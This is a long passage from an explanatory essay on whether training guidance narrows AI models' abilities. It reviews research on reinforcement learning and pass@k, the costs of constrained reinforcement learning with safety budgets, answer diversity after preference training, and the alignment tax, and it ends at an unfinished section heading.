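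$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With four answers, one of them correct, and $k=2$, this gives $1-3/6=0.5$.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested several open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, one 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

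With so many attempts, a model might guess an answer without solving the problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics questions, the base model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hardest it answered correctly. The pattern was similar in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

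They also followed one model through 450 training steps. On problems outside the training set, its score with one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its score with 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Most of the single-attempt gain came in the first 150 steps, when the 256-attempt score had dropped by less than a point. Six training algorithms gave similar results at that stage, all within about 2 points of the base model at 256 attempts. The evidence that training concentrates existing abilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that it destroys many of them.

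Less varied output accounted for only part of the narrowing. When the researchers made the trained model's word choices as random as the base model's, it solved more problems, but still fewer than the base model. Adding a mild KL penalty left the single-attempt score about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to the enormous number of possible texts. A model that wrote at random would never produce a proof, so it needs habits from pretraining to earn any reward. Those habits also determine which solutions it tries. Answers that depart far from those habits are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training strengthens what the model already tends to do.

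Copying a stronger model had the opposite effect. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on R1's written solutions, a technique called distillation, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek had similar results with a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 47.0% on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% after copying R1. For these smaller models, examples raised the limit that trial and error couldn't get past. Because the teacher was a machine, these results don't prove that human examples would do the same, but they do suggest that imitation itself doesn't cause the ceiling. The limit depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the model could find alone.

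### Can longer training go beyond the base model?

Other researchers have replied that Yue and colleagues' models hadn't trained for long enough or on a wide enough range of tasks. In their 2025 paper *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on more varied problems, and periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model. They report that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it was given, and that the gains were largest where the starting model was weakest.

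*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities its base model lacks, if the training problems follow a planned order, called a curriculum. Order could matter because, under DeepSeek's algorithm, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems may help it solve that problem for the first time. If so, more guidance about what to practise would widen what the model can learn, much as slower deer helped the hunting agents.

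Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allowed 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 98%, it completes the task two times out of three. It has learned no new step, but for any practical purpose it can now do something it couldn't do before. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would succeed given enough attempts, and they defend their limits of 128 to 1,024 attempts as realistic.

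Neither side's result fits the idea that human guidance causes the narrowing. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the rewards came from automatic checks of the final answer, and no human judged how the models reasoned. This training reduced the number of problems the models could solve.

### When the rules change

Human examples might also limit a model by tying it to the conditions in which people produced them. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning on two kinds of task, testing the models under rules that differ from those used in training. One task is a card game in which the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task is to find a route through city streets, and the test changes how the model must describe directions.

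Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards improved performance under the changed rules, while models trained to copy examples tended to keep applying the old ones. The same difference appeared when the pictures changed instead of the rules. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to imitate can get a perfect score by reproducing "king means 10" wherever the examples do, whether or not it uses the instructions. But the models still needed some fine-tuning on examples to make their answer format consistent before reinforcement learning could improve them.

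The choice of examples may explain part of this gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both pictures and text, proposes narrowing it by filtering the training data. It also notes that small models trained to copy a stronger model's solutions can sometimes reason better than models trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's algorithm does some filtering itself, because the model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning copies every example, including those too easy or too hard to teach the model much. Choosing examples more carefully might therefore remove some of fine-tuning's disadvantage.

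## What does a safety constraint cost a policy?

Of all the forms of guidance, a safety constraint should best fit the claim that guidance narrows behaviour, because it exists to rule some behaviour out, whereas rewards and examples push a policy towards some behaviour. A constraint does shrink the set of allowed policies, but the reward lost depends on which policies it excludes and how well training searches the rest.

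### The best policy within a budget

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a controller with several objectives at once, such as short delays and high throughput, which minimises one cost while keeping the others within fixed limits. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the total reward a policy $\pi$ earns on average, $J_c(\pi)$ its average total cost, and $d$ the budget for that cost. The best the agent can do is

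$$V(d)=\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

Every policy within the cost budget $d$ is also available without the budget, so the constrained maximum can't be higher than the unconstrained one. If the best unconstrained policy is already within the budget, the two maxima are equal.

The budget limits the average cost across episodes, so an agent with a budget of 25 can incur a cost of 100 in one episode if lower costs in others keep the average within budget. The limit is hard guidance for the policy as a whole, but it might not forbid any particular action. Designers can also use stricter versions, such as a limit on the chance of a very high-cost episode or a separate limit for every situation.

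### The price of safety

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route through a crowded hall, which pays 10 and has an expected cost of 0.2 collisions, or a slow route around it, which pays 7 and costs nothing. If it takes the fast route with probability $p$, it earns $7+3p$ on average at a cost of $0.2p$. A budget of $d$ allows $p=5d$, up to a maximum of 1, so

$$V(d)=\begin{cases}7+15d & \text{if } d\le 0.2\\ 10 & \text{if } d>0.2\end{cases}$$

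Each extra unit of budget is worth 15 until the budget reaches 0.2, and nothing after that. The Lagrangian, a standard tool for constrained problems, turns this into a price:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad\lambda\ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount subtracted from the agent's reward for each unit of cost above the budget, or added for each unit left unused. With a budget of 0.1, the fast route is worth $10-0.1\lambda$ and the slow one $7+0.1\lambda$. The right $\lambda$ makes the larger of these two values as small as possible. This happens at $\lambda=15$, where both routes are worth 8.5, the same as the reward from the best mixture of the two. Altman derives the same kind of result for any problem with finitely many situations by rewriting it as a linear program.

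Suppose the robot discovers a third route, along a service corridor, which gives a reward of 9.5 and has a safety cost of zero. Under a budget of zero, the loss falls from 3 to 0.5 and the price of safety falls from 15 to 2.5, although the rule and the building haven't changed. If the maximum is taken over every possible policy, the price was always 2.5, and 15 was only the price among the routes the robot knew.

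Discoveries can also increase the reward an agent loses by staying safe. If the robot instead found a way through the hall with a reward of 14 and a cost of 0.2, the loss under a zero budget would rise to 4.5, even with the service corridor available. We therefore can't tell from the theory whether this loss shrinks or grows as agents improve, because that depends on whether they find better safe policies or better unsafe ones.

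### How training sets the price

A designer doesn't usually know the right price in advance, but training can adjust it after each round:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the agent exceeds its budget and falls while it has budget to spare. If the price starts at zero, the delivery robot first takes the fast route every time. Once the price passes 15, it switches to the slow route, and the price starts to fall again.

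Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared this rule with a method that recalculates the penalty for unsafe behaviour from scratch at every update. They trained simulated robots to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area, or to collect green apples while avoiding red bombs. Recalculating the penalty kept unsafe behaviour close to the allowed limit throughout training, while gradual adjustment often overshot or undershot it. Starting the gradually adjusted penalty at 1,000 kept the simplest robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward. Under gradual adjustment, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run. Running changed the penalty needed to keep it safe, much as a new route does in the example, and the penalty couldn't rise quickly enough to prevent a sharp increase in unsafe behaviour.

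Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the four-legged robot far exceeded the limit, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The route example suggests why the workable range is so narrow. The robot always takes the fast route if the fixed penalty is below 15 and never takes it if the penalty is above 15. The KL penalty in preference training is also fixed, but it applies to distance from a reference model, not to harm.

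### Measured losses

The first large benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning was Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built from 18 simulated tasks. Three kinds of robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, with a new layout in every episode. The limit was a cost of 25 over 1,000 steps. Averaged over all the tasks, and as a share of what an unconstrained agent trained with PPO achieved, the results were:

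| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with an adjusted price | 24% | 3% |
| TRPO, no constraint | 109% | 113% |
| TRPO with an adjusted price | 33% | 2% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 78% | 59% |

PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms. The methods that came close to the safety limit earned at most a third of PPO's reward. The 2017 method exceeded the limit on almost every task, which contradicts its earlier results.

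Safety itself probably doesn't require giving up this much reward. A four-legged robot called Doggo learned to walk well without a constraint, but with an adjusted penalty for mistakes it earned 0% or 5% of PPO's reward, depending on the algorithm. On the same kinds of task, the simplest robot earned 35% or 57%. Both robots faced the same kinds of hazard, so a good safe path for one would probably suit the other. More likely, Doggo failed to learn to walk while being penalised for every mistake, and Ray and colleagues conclude that such tasks need better algorithms.

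Newer experiments with longer training support this reading. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, tested seven methods that take account of cost, along with unconstrained PPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each run lasted 500 million steps, and they repeated it from ten random starting points. The limit was again 25. In this selection, the cost stands in brackets after the reward:

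| Task | PPO, no constraint | PPO with an adjusted price | Best method within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block to a goal, level 1 | 64.5 (228) | 26.6 (18) | 64.3 (24) |
| Humanoid with a speed limit, level 1 | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12) | 2,443 (12) |
| Humanoid under a low ceiling, level 1 | 5,230 (20) | 2,793 (6) | 4,848 (17) |
| Spider with two feet off the ground, level 1 | 16.8 (60) | 15.5 (10) | 16.6 (12) |
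| Spider with four feet off the ground, level 3 | 15.6 (136) | 0.0 (1) | 0.1 (1) |

On the pushing task, one method cut the cost by almost 90% and lost practically no reward, while the adjusted-price method lost more than half of its reward. That loss was mostly due to settings. In shorter runs, Tomilin and colleagues lowered the setting that limits how much each update can change the policy, and the adjusted-price method's reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2 while its cost stayed just under the limit. That is more reward than the unconstrained agent earned, although they didn't retune that agent, which might have improved as well.

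The speed limit is different because the humanoid earns more reward by moving forward faster, so some of that loss is unavoidable for any policy that obeys the limit.

Under the low ceiling, PPO stayed within the limit without being trained to. The limit excluded nothing that PPO had learned to do, so it should not have reduced reward, but the methods trained to respect it scored between 1,847 and 4,848. Their lower reward must come from how they train, or from chance, since even ten runs leave an uncertainty of about 30% on the hardest tasks.

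The results for the six-legged spider are the hardest to interpret. Lifting two feet barely reduced its performance, but when it had to walk on its two middle feet, no method that stayed within the limit got it to move usefully. There may be no good way to walk like that, or training may have failed to find one, and the benchmark results don't show which.

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the budget of the adjusted-price method. Lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. The theory predicts this, because an agent that can mix two policies can do at least as well as the average of the two. In the route example, lowering the budget from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the reward by 1.5, while raising the budget to 0.3 adds nothing.

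The amount of reward lost also varies between methods when the agent has to infer the constraint from demonstrations. On one navigation task in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), methods with similar safety kept 14%, 20% or 46% of the unconstrained reward. A designer who tried only the method that kept 14% would have greatly overestimated how much reward must be given up for that level of safety.

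Researchers now apply constraints to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and written instructions and produce a robot's movements. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalizing average safety cost with an adjustable weight often leaves a robot too cautious or still unsafe. Its method estimates from images whether the robot can still stay out of danger. Training optimizes only for the task while the robot can, and only for recovery when it is close to the point where it no longer can. Across five benchmarks, safety cost was 57% lower on average than with SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher. This means some of the success SafeVLA gave up was not necessary for its level of safety. However, both methods are constrained, so the comparison doesn't measure how much success is lost relative to an unconstrained model.

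### Limits on practice

A limit on the finished policy differs from a limit on what the agent may try during training. Suppose the delivery robot has to practise in the service corridor before it can drive there safely, and its first 50 trips each carry a 10% risk of a collision. If the zero budget applies only to the finished policy, the robot can practise and end up with a policy that meets the budget and earns 9.5. If the budget applies to every training trip, practising in the corridor would break it, so the robot stays on the slow route and earns 7 for ever.

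Most constrained methods break their limits during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four of them on the easiest level of each task. On the task that limits a humanoid's speed, three of the four exceeded the budget at some point, although all four finished within it. All four noticeably exceeded it on the pushing task and on one where the agent circles a point, because an agent has to find out which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. On five of the eight tasks, one method, P3O, learned faster than both methods that adjust their penalty for violations, but it also had the largest violations on seven of the eight.

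They also tested whether unconstrained practice helps. They trained agents on the hardest level without any constraint for half of the training steps, then used a constrained method for the other half. This improved the results on a task where a two-legged walker must step around hazards. Agents trained with the constraint from the start had become too cautious and left much of their budget unused. On a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, all but one of the methods were still breaking the limit at the end, and on a navigation task the unconstrained practice didn't improve the results. Unconstrained practice can therefore uncover good safe policies, but it can also teach habits that later training doesn't remove.

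A simulator avoids the dilemma if it is accurate enough. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned video model that predicts the results of a robot's actions and how unsafe they would be, so the robot can try risky actions in simulation. This only helps if the model predicts accidents correctly, and its training data may include few of them.

Some rules for safe practice exclude good actions as well as dangerous ones. One proposal forbids an agent from entering any situation it can't get back from, so that it can undo every mistake. Ray and colleagues object that this also rules out good actions that are irreversible. A cooking robot under this rule could never crack an egg, for example.

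### When a constraint speeds up learning

A constraint can't raise the best possible reward, but it can raise the reward an agent actually reaches by removing options that waste its time. In DoorKey, a grid task with a key and a locked door, two of the seven actions, dropping an item and declaring the task finished, are useless. Forbidding them would leave the agent every solution it needed and raise the chance of randomly finding a particular ten-action solution 29-fold, to about one in 10 million attempts.

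Ray and colleagues similarly conjecture that separating what an agent should achieve from what it must never do will give it a narrower and more useful space to search as it learns. They also think prohibitions will carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. Their experiments didn't test either idea.

The closest thing to direct evidence in the newer benchmark is a navigation task with 16 hazards, eight of them solid obstacles. Unconstrained PPO scored 30.0 with a safety cost of 97, while two constrained methods scored 64.1 and 73.3 and kept the cost within the limit of 25. But a third method scored 61.3 while exceeding the limit by more than PPO did, and the adjusted-penalty version of PPO scored only 16.7. Differences between the algorithms therefore seem to explain the scores better than the constraint does.

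Constraints applied at run time show a clearer gain. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) added a safety layer to existing vision-language-action models that corrects a robot's movements to prevent collisions. The robots avoided obstacles over 50% more often and completed nearly 10% more of their tasks, probably because a collision often ruins the task. The layer didn't change what the models had learned, so this is evidence about performance rather than learning.

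A prohibition that prevents useless search in one task can remove a needed skill in a slightly different one. In BlockedUnlockPickup, the grid task with a ball in front of the door, the agent can carry only one thing at a time, so it has to pick up the ball and put it down somewhere else before it can fetch the key. A ban on dropping items speeds up the search in DoorKey, but it would make this task impossible.

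## Does training on human preferences make a model's answers more alike?

Language models usually give less varied answers after preference training, even though the training doesn't rule out any answer. How much variety they lose should depend on how much the rewards for different answers differ and how strongly the KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Raters' preference for familiar text seems to reduce variety further. But a large part of the reduction can happen earlier, when models learn from examples.

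### From comparisons to a new policy

Kirk and colleagues followed the usual steps in their experiment with summaries. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on a collection of about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then built a reward model from the same base model by adding an output that gives each summary a single number, and trained it on their 64,000 comparisons to give the preferred summary the higher number. The standard formula for this, the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference in reward into a probability:

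$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A's reward is 0.5 higher than answer B's, raters should choose A 62% of the time. If it is 1 higher, they should choose A 73% of the time.

In the last step, they used PPO to train the fine-tuned model against this reward model, with a KL penalty of weight 0.05. The penalty was for moving away from the fine-tuned model, not the original base model, so it did nothing to restore any variety the model had already lost while learning from examples.

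Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and is designed to reach the same best policy as training with one.

### How a small preference becomes a near-certainty

For a single prompt, the preference-training objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

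As in the example of the two synonyms, the solution multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Dividing by the total, $Z$, makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

To check this, solve for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into $J$:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

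Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | After training, $\beta=1$ | After training, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 | 54% | 99.2% |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 25% | 0.5% |
| C | 20% | 0.5 | 16% | 0.3% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 5% | 0.001% |

According to the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose A over B only 62% of the time, but with the weaker penalty, the trained model gives A about 200 times as often as B. B and C have the same reward, so they keep their original ratio of 3 to 2 whatever the penalty. If all four rewards were equal, training would not change how often the model gives each answer.

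The narrowing therefore comes from differences in reward combined with a weak penalty. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so a weight such as 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Real training may also stop well before reaching the optimum.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

In this formula, equally good answers keep their original ratio only if raters score them equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that they don't, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They modelled the reward as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being typical:

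$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The base model's own probability serves here as a measure of how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer, even if all of them are equally good.

To test for such a bonus, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and measured the probability that two large base models assigned to each answer. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

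If the four answers in the table were equally good, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 would raise A's probability from 40% to 48% with $\beta=1$, and to 87% with $\beta=0.1$. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from average probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer.

I think the test is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that they do so regardless of quality. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear writing may also be more predictable. Still, the proposal would explain why a better reward model might not help, because if the bias is in the ratings, an accurate reward model will reproduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that the problem persists as the amount of preference data grows.

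A small study of poetry supports the same conclusion. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had crowd workers compare poems by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two post-trained versions of it. The workers judged originality, pleasantness and personal preference separately. On all four topics, the base model wrote the most original poem and a post-trained model wrote the most pleasant one. Across the poems, preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training on such preferences would reward pleasantness but not originality.

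A single reward also hides disagreement between raters. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to judge each of many pairs of answers to open-ended questions, and the raters often disagreed about which was better. Reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that divided the raters. An answer that half the raters love and half dislike can have a lower average score than one that everyone finds acceptable, and training will then make the divisive answer rarer.

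### Which stage removes the variety?

Kirk and colleagues compared their preference-trained models with models that had only learned from examples. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured how much the outputs differed in wording, meaning and logical content. Preference training substantially reduced the variety of outputs for the same input. On some measures, outputs for different inputs also became more alike. But the preference-trained models performed better, both on the kind of input they had trained on and on unfamiliar kinds. The summarising model, for example, was trained on Reddit posts and also tested on news articles.

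Later studies followed models through each stage from the base model onwards. Karouzos and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, and Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3, a post-trained Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives the share of the base model's variety in meaning that remained:

| Model | After learning from examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
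| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% |
| Tulu 3, poems | 46% | 24% |

Most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3 Think's answers came before preference training, when the model was trained on 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models. Those examples probably taught it a uniform way of answering. Olmo 3 Instruct started from that narrowed model, and training on examples from a wider range of sources restored much of the variety. Preference training then removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had less left. So the effect of preference training depends heavily on the training before it, and more varied examples can partly reverse an earlier loss.

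Karouzos and colleagues also found that counting different words can be misleading about how varied a model's answers are. On a story-writing task, Olmo 3 Think used much more varied wording than the base model, but the variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 means identical.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Similarity between models also matters if many people use the same few models. Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists, scoring identical lists as 1. In their detailed results, which cover 25 models, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different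 models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that these scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which were only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even under a sampling method intended to add variety. Answering the same request therefore explains much, but not all, of the measured similarity.

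Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including several from 2026. About 80% of the responses compared time to a river, compared with 90% in the original researchers' data from 43 other models. Responses about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reflecting human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

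Neither study shows how much of the similarity is due to preference training, because neither compares models before and after it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may resemble each other because they share training data or learn from each other's output.

### When losing variety means losing ability

When a question has one right answer, a model's answers can become more alike simply because it makes fewer mistakes. This happened with Olmo 3 on school mathematics problems, where 16 answers from its final versions contained the equivalent of only about 1.3 different ones. The loss of variety was also larger on easier tasks. After learning from examples, Olmo 3 Think got 92% of the school problems right and kept 36% of the base model's variety. On harder geometry problems, it got 50% right and kept 54%.

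Stories have no single right answer, and the effect of training on them depends on whether we consider one story or many. In Karouzos and colleagues' test, another language model preferred the final Olmo 3 versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but variety fell by 63%. Someone who wants one story is better off with the trained model, but a teacher who collects 30 of its stories may find them repetitive. A version trained only with outcome rewards kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

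In some tasks, being unpredictable is the skill itself. West and Potts had models play rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game against an opponent that could see the probability of each move and chose the best reply. The scores below, for 70-billion-parameter models, are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hiding game |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
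| Llama 3.1 base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after learning from examples | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Each stage of Tulu's training up to this point made it easier to beat. Because these versions all come from the same base model, the comparison is good evidence that post-training removed a competence the base model had. Similarly, when asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model spread its answers fairly evenly, while the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones. A developer could easily fix these tasks by giving the model a random number generator, but that wouldn't help it choose among ideas for a poem.

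A lack of variety can also harm other models trained on the output. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions each, then trained three smaller models on the questions. Training on questions requested one at a time lowered the smaller models' average score on three tests from 32.8% to 30.6%, while training on questions produced with the researchers' most effective prompt for variety raised it from 32.8% to 37.5%.

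### Can users get the variety back?

A different prompt can bring back some of the answers that preference training makes less likely, so training has not erased them all. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several answers at once with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. A model that always tells the same joke when asked for one then has to produce four others. With this prompt, the preference-trained Tulu model's poems had 67% of the base model's variety, compared with 24% when the researchers asked for one poem at a time. The remaining third might be gone, or this prompt might not recover it.

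Asking for probabilities may not be necessary to get varied answers. When people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), ordinary requests scored 1.83, requests for a list scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling, which asks for a list with probabilities, scored 3.01. Asking for a list helped much less with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models with up to 100 answers per question. GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when asked for all of them, but 87% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did about one point better with the probabilities.

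Asking a model for a list of answers can restore their range without making them random. When West and Potts asked for a sequence of ten random numbers, some of the larger post-trained models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did. But they usually avoided repeating any number, whereas a random sequence of that length typically contains about three repeats. An opponent who noticed this pattern could exploit it.

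Schaeffer and colleagues tried changing the request, for example by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Their measures of variety rose sharply, so the text clearly became more varied, but it's less clear that the change produced more ideas. The most common idea's share of the responses they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but many more responses became impossible to classify. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

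Raising a model's temperature setting, which makes its choices more random, is a cruder remedy. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. Applying $T=10$ to the last column of the four-answer table restores variety, with probabilities of 40%, 24%, 23% and 13%. But a nonsense answer with a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of zero would now appear about 4% of the time, and a great many such answers are possible. Real models apply temperature to each token instead of whole answers, but the problem is similar, and Jiang and colleagues note that high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text.

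Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't solve the problem alone. Their main test stopped Olmo 3 Think from writing out its reasoning before it answered, which lowered its accuracy on hard tasks without making its answers more varied. That is good evidence that the reasoning format didn't cause the lack of variety, but the experiments with prompts show that other changes during use can recover some of it.

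Developers can also change the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this. DivPO selects training answers that are good but rare, Spectrum Tuning trains on many different valid answers to the same request, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. All three add human guidance to widen the model's output, so more guidance doesn't have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models start out too varied for the task, and that training on suitable examples can bring a model closer to the intended amount of variety, whether it starts with too much or too little.

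## Does safety training lower a language model's abilities?

Training a language model to avoid harmful answers sometimes lowers its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Measured losses range from nothing to about half the original score, and some models' scores have risen. Lower scores are hard to interpret because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, even when the model could have answered correctly.

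### What the alignment tax measures

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax by testing a model before and after safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

$$\text{tax}=\Phi(\theta_{\text{before}})-\Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\Phi$ for its score on general tests. A model that falls from 80% to 77% pays a tax of 3 points, and one that rises to 82% pays −2. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts any gain as a tax of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes the answer to the question that the measurements are meant to settle.

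The term "alignment tax" can also cover development costs and delays before release, which Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) separates from lost performance. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used model trained on human preferences, cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from. The work took about nine months at first and later about three. Only lost performance bears on whether guidance makes a model less capable. Leike suggests measuring that loss as the extra computation needed to make up for it. If a model has to write two answers and keep the better one to regain its old score, the tax is 100%.

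### Early results

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, began with a prompt instead of preference training, placing 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant (4,600 words) before each request. With the prompt, small models did worse on language and programming tests, presumably because it confused them, while larger models did about as well as before.

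In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with preference training. Small models lost considerable ability, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters answered questions better than before without worked examples in the prompt, and as well as before with them. Models first trained on code also became better at programming. Bai and colleagues suspected that larger models are less prone to forgetting, as earlier research had found.

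According to Leike, the first version of InstructGPT got worse at some question-answering and translation tests, and mixing pretraining text into the later training removed most but not all of the loss. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) still calls the method "low-tax", partly because the final training run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computation that GPT-3 needed.

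### A larger loss in reasoning models

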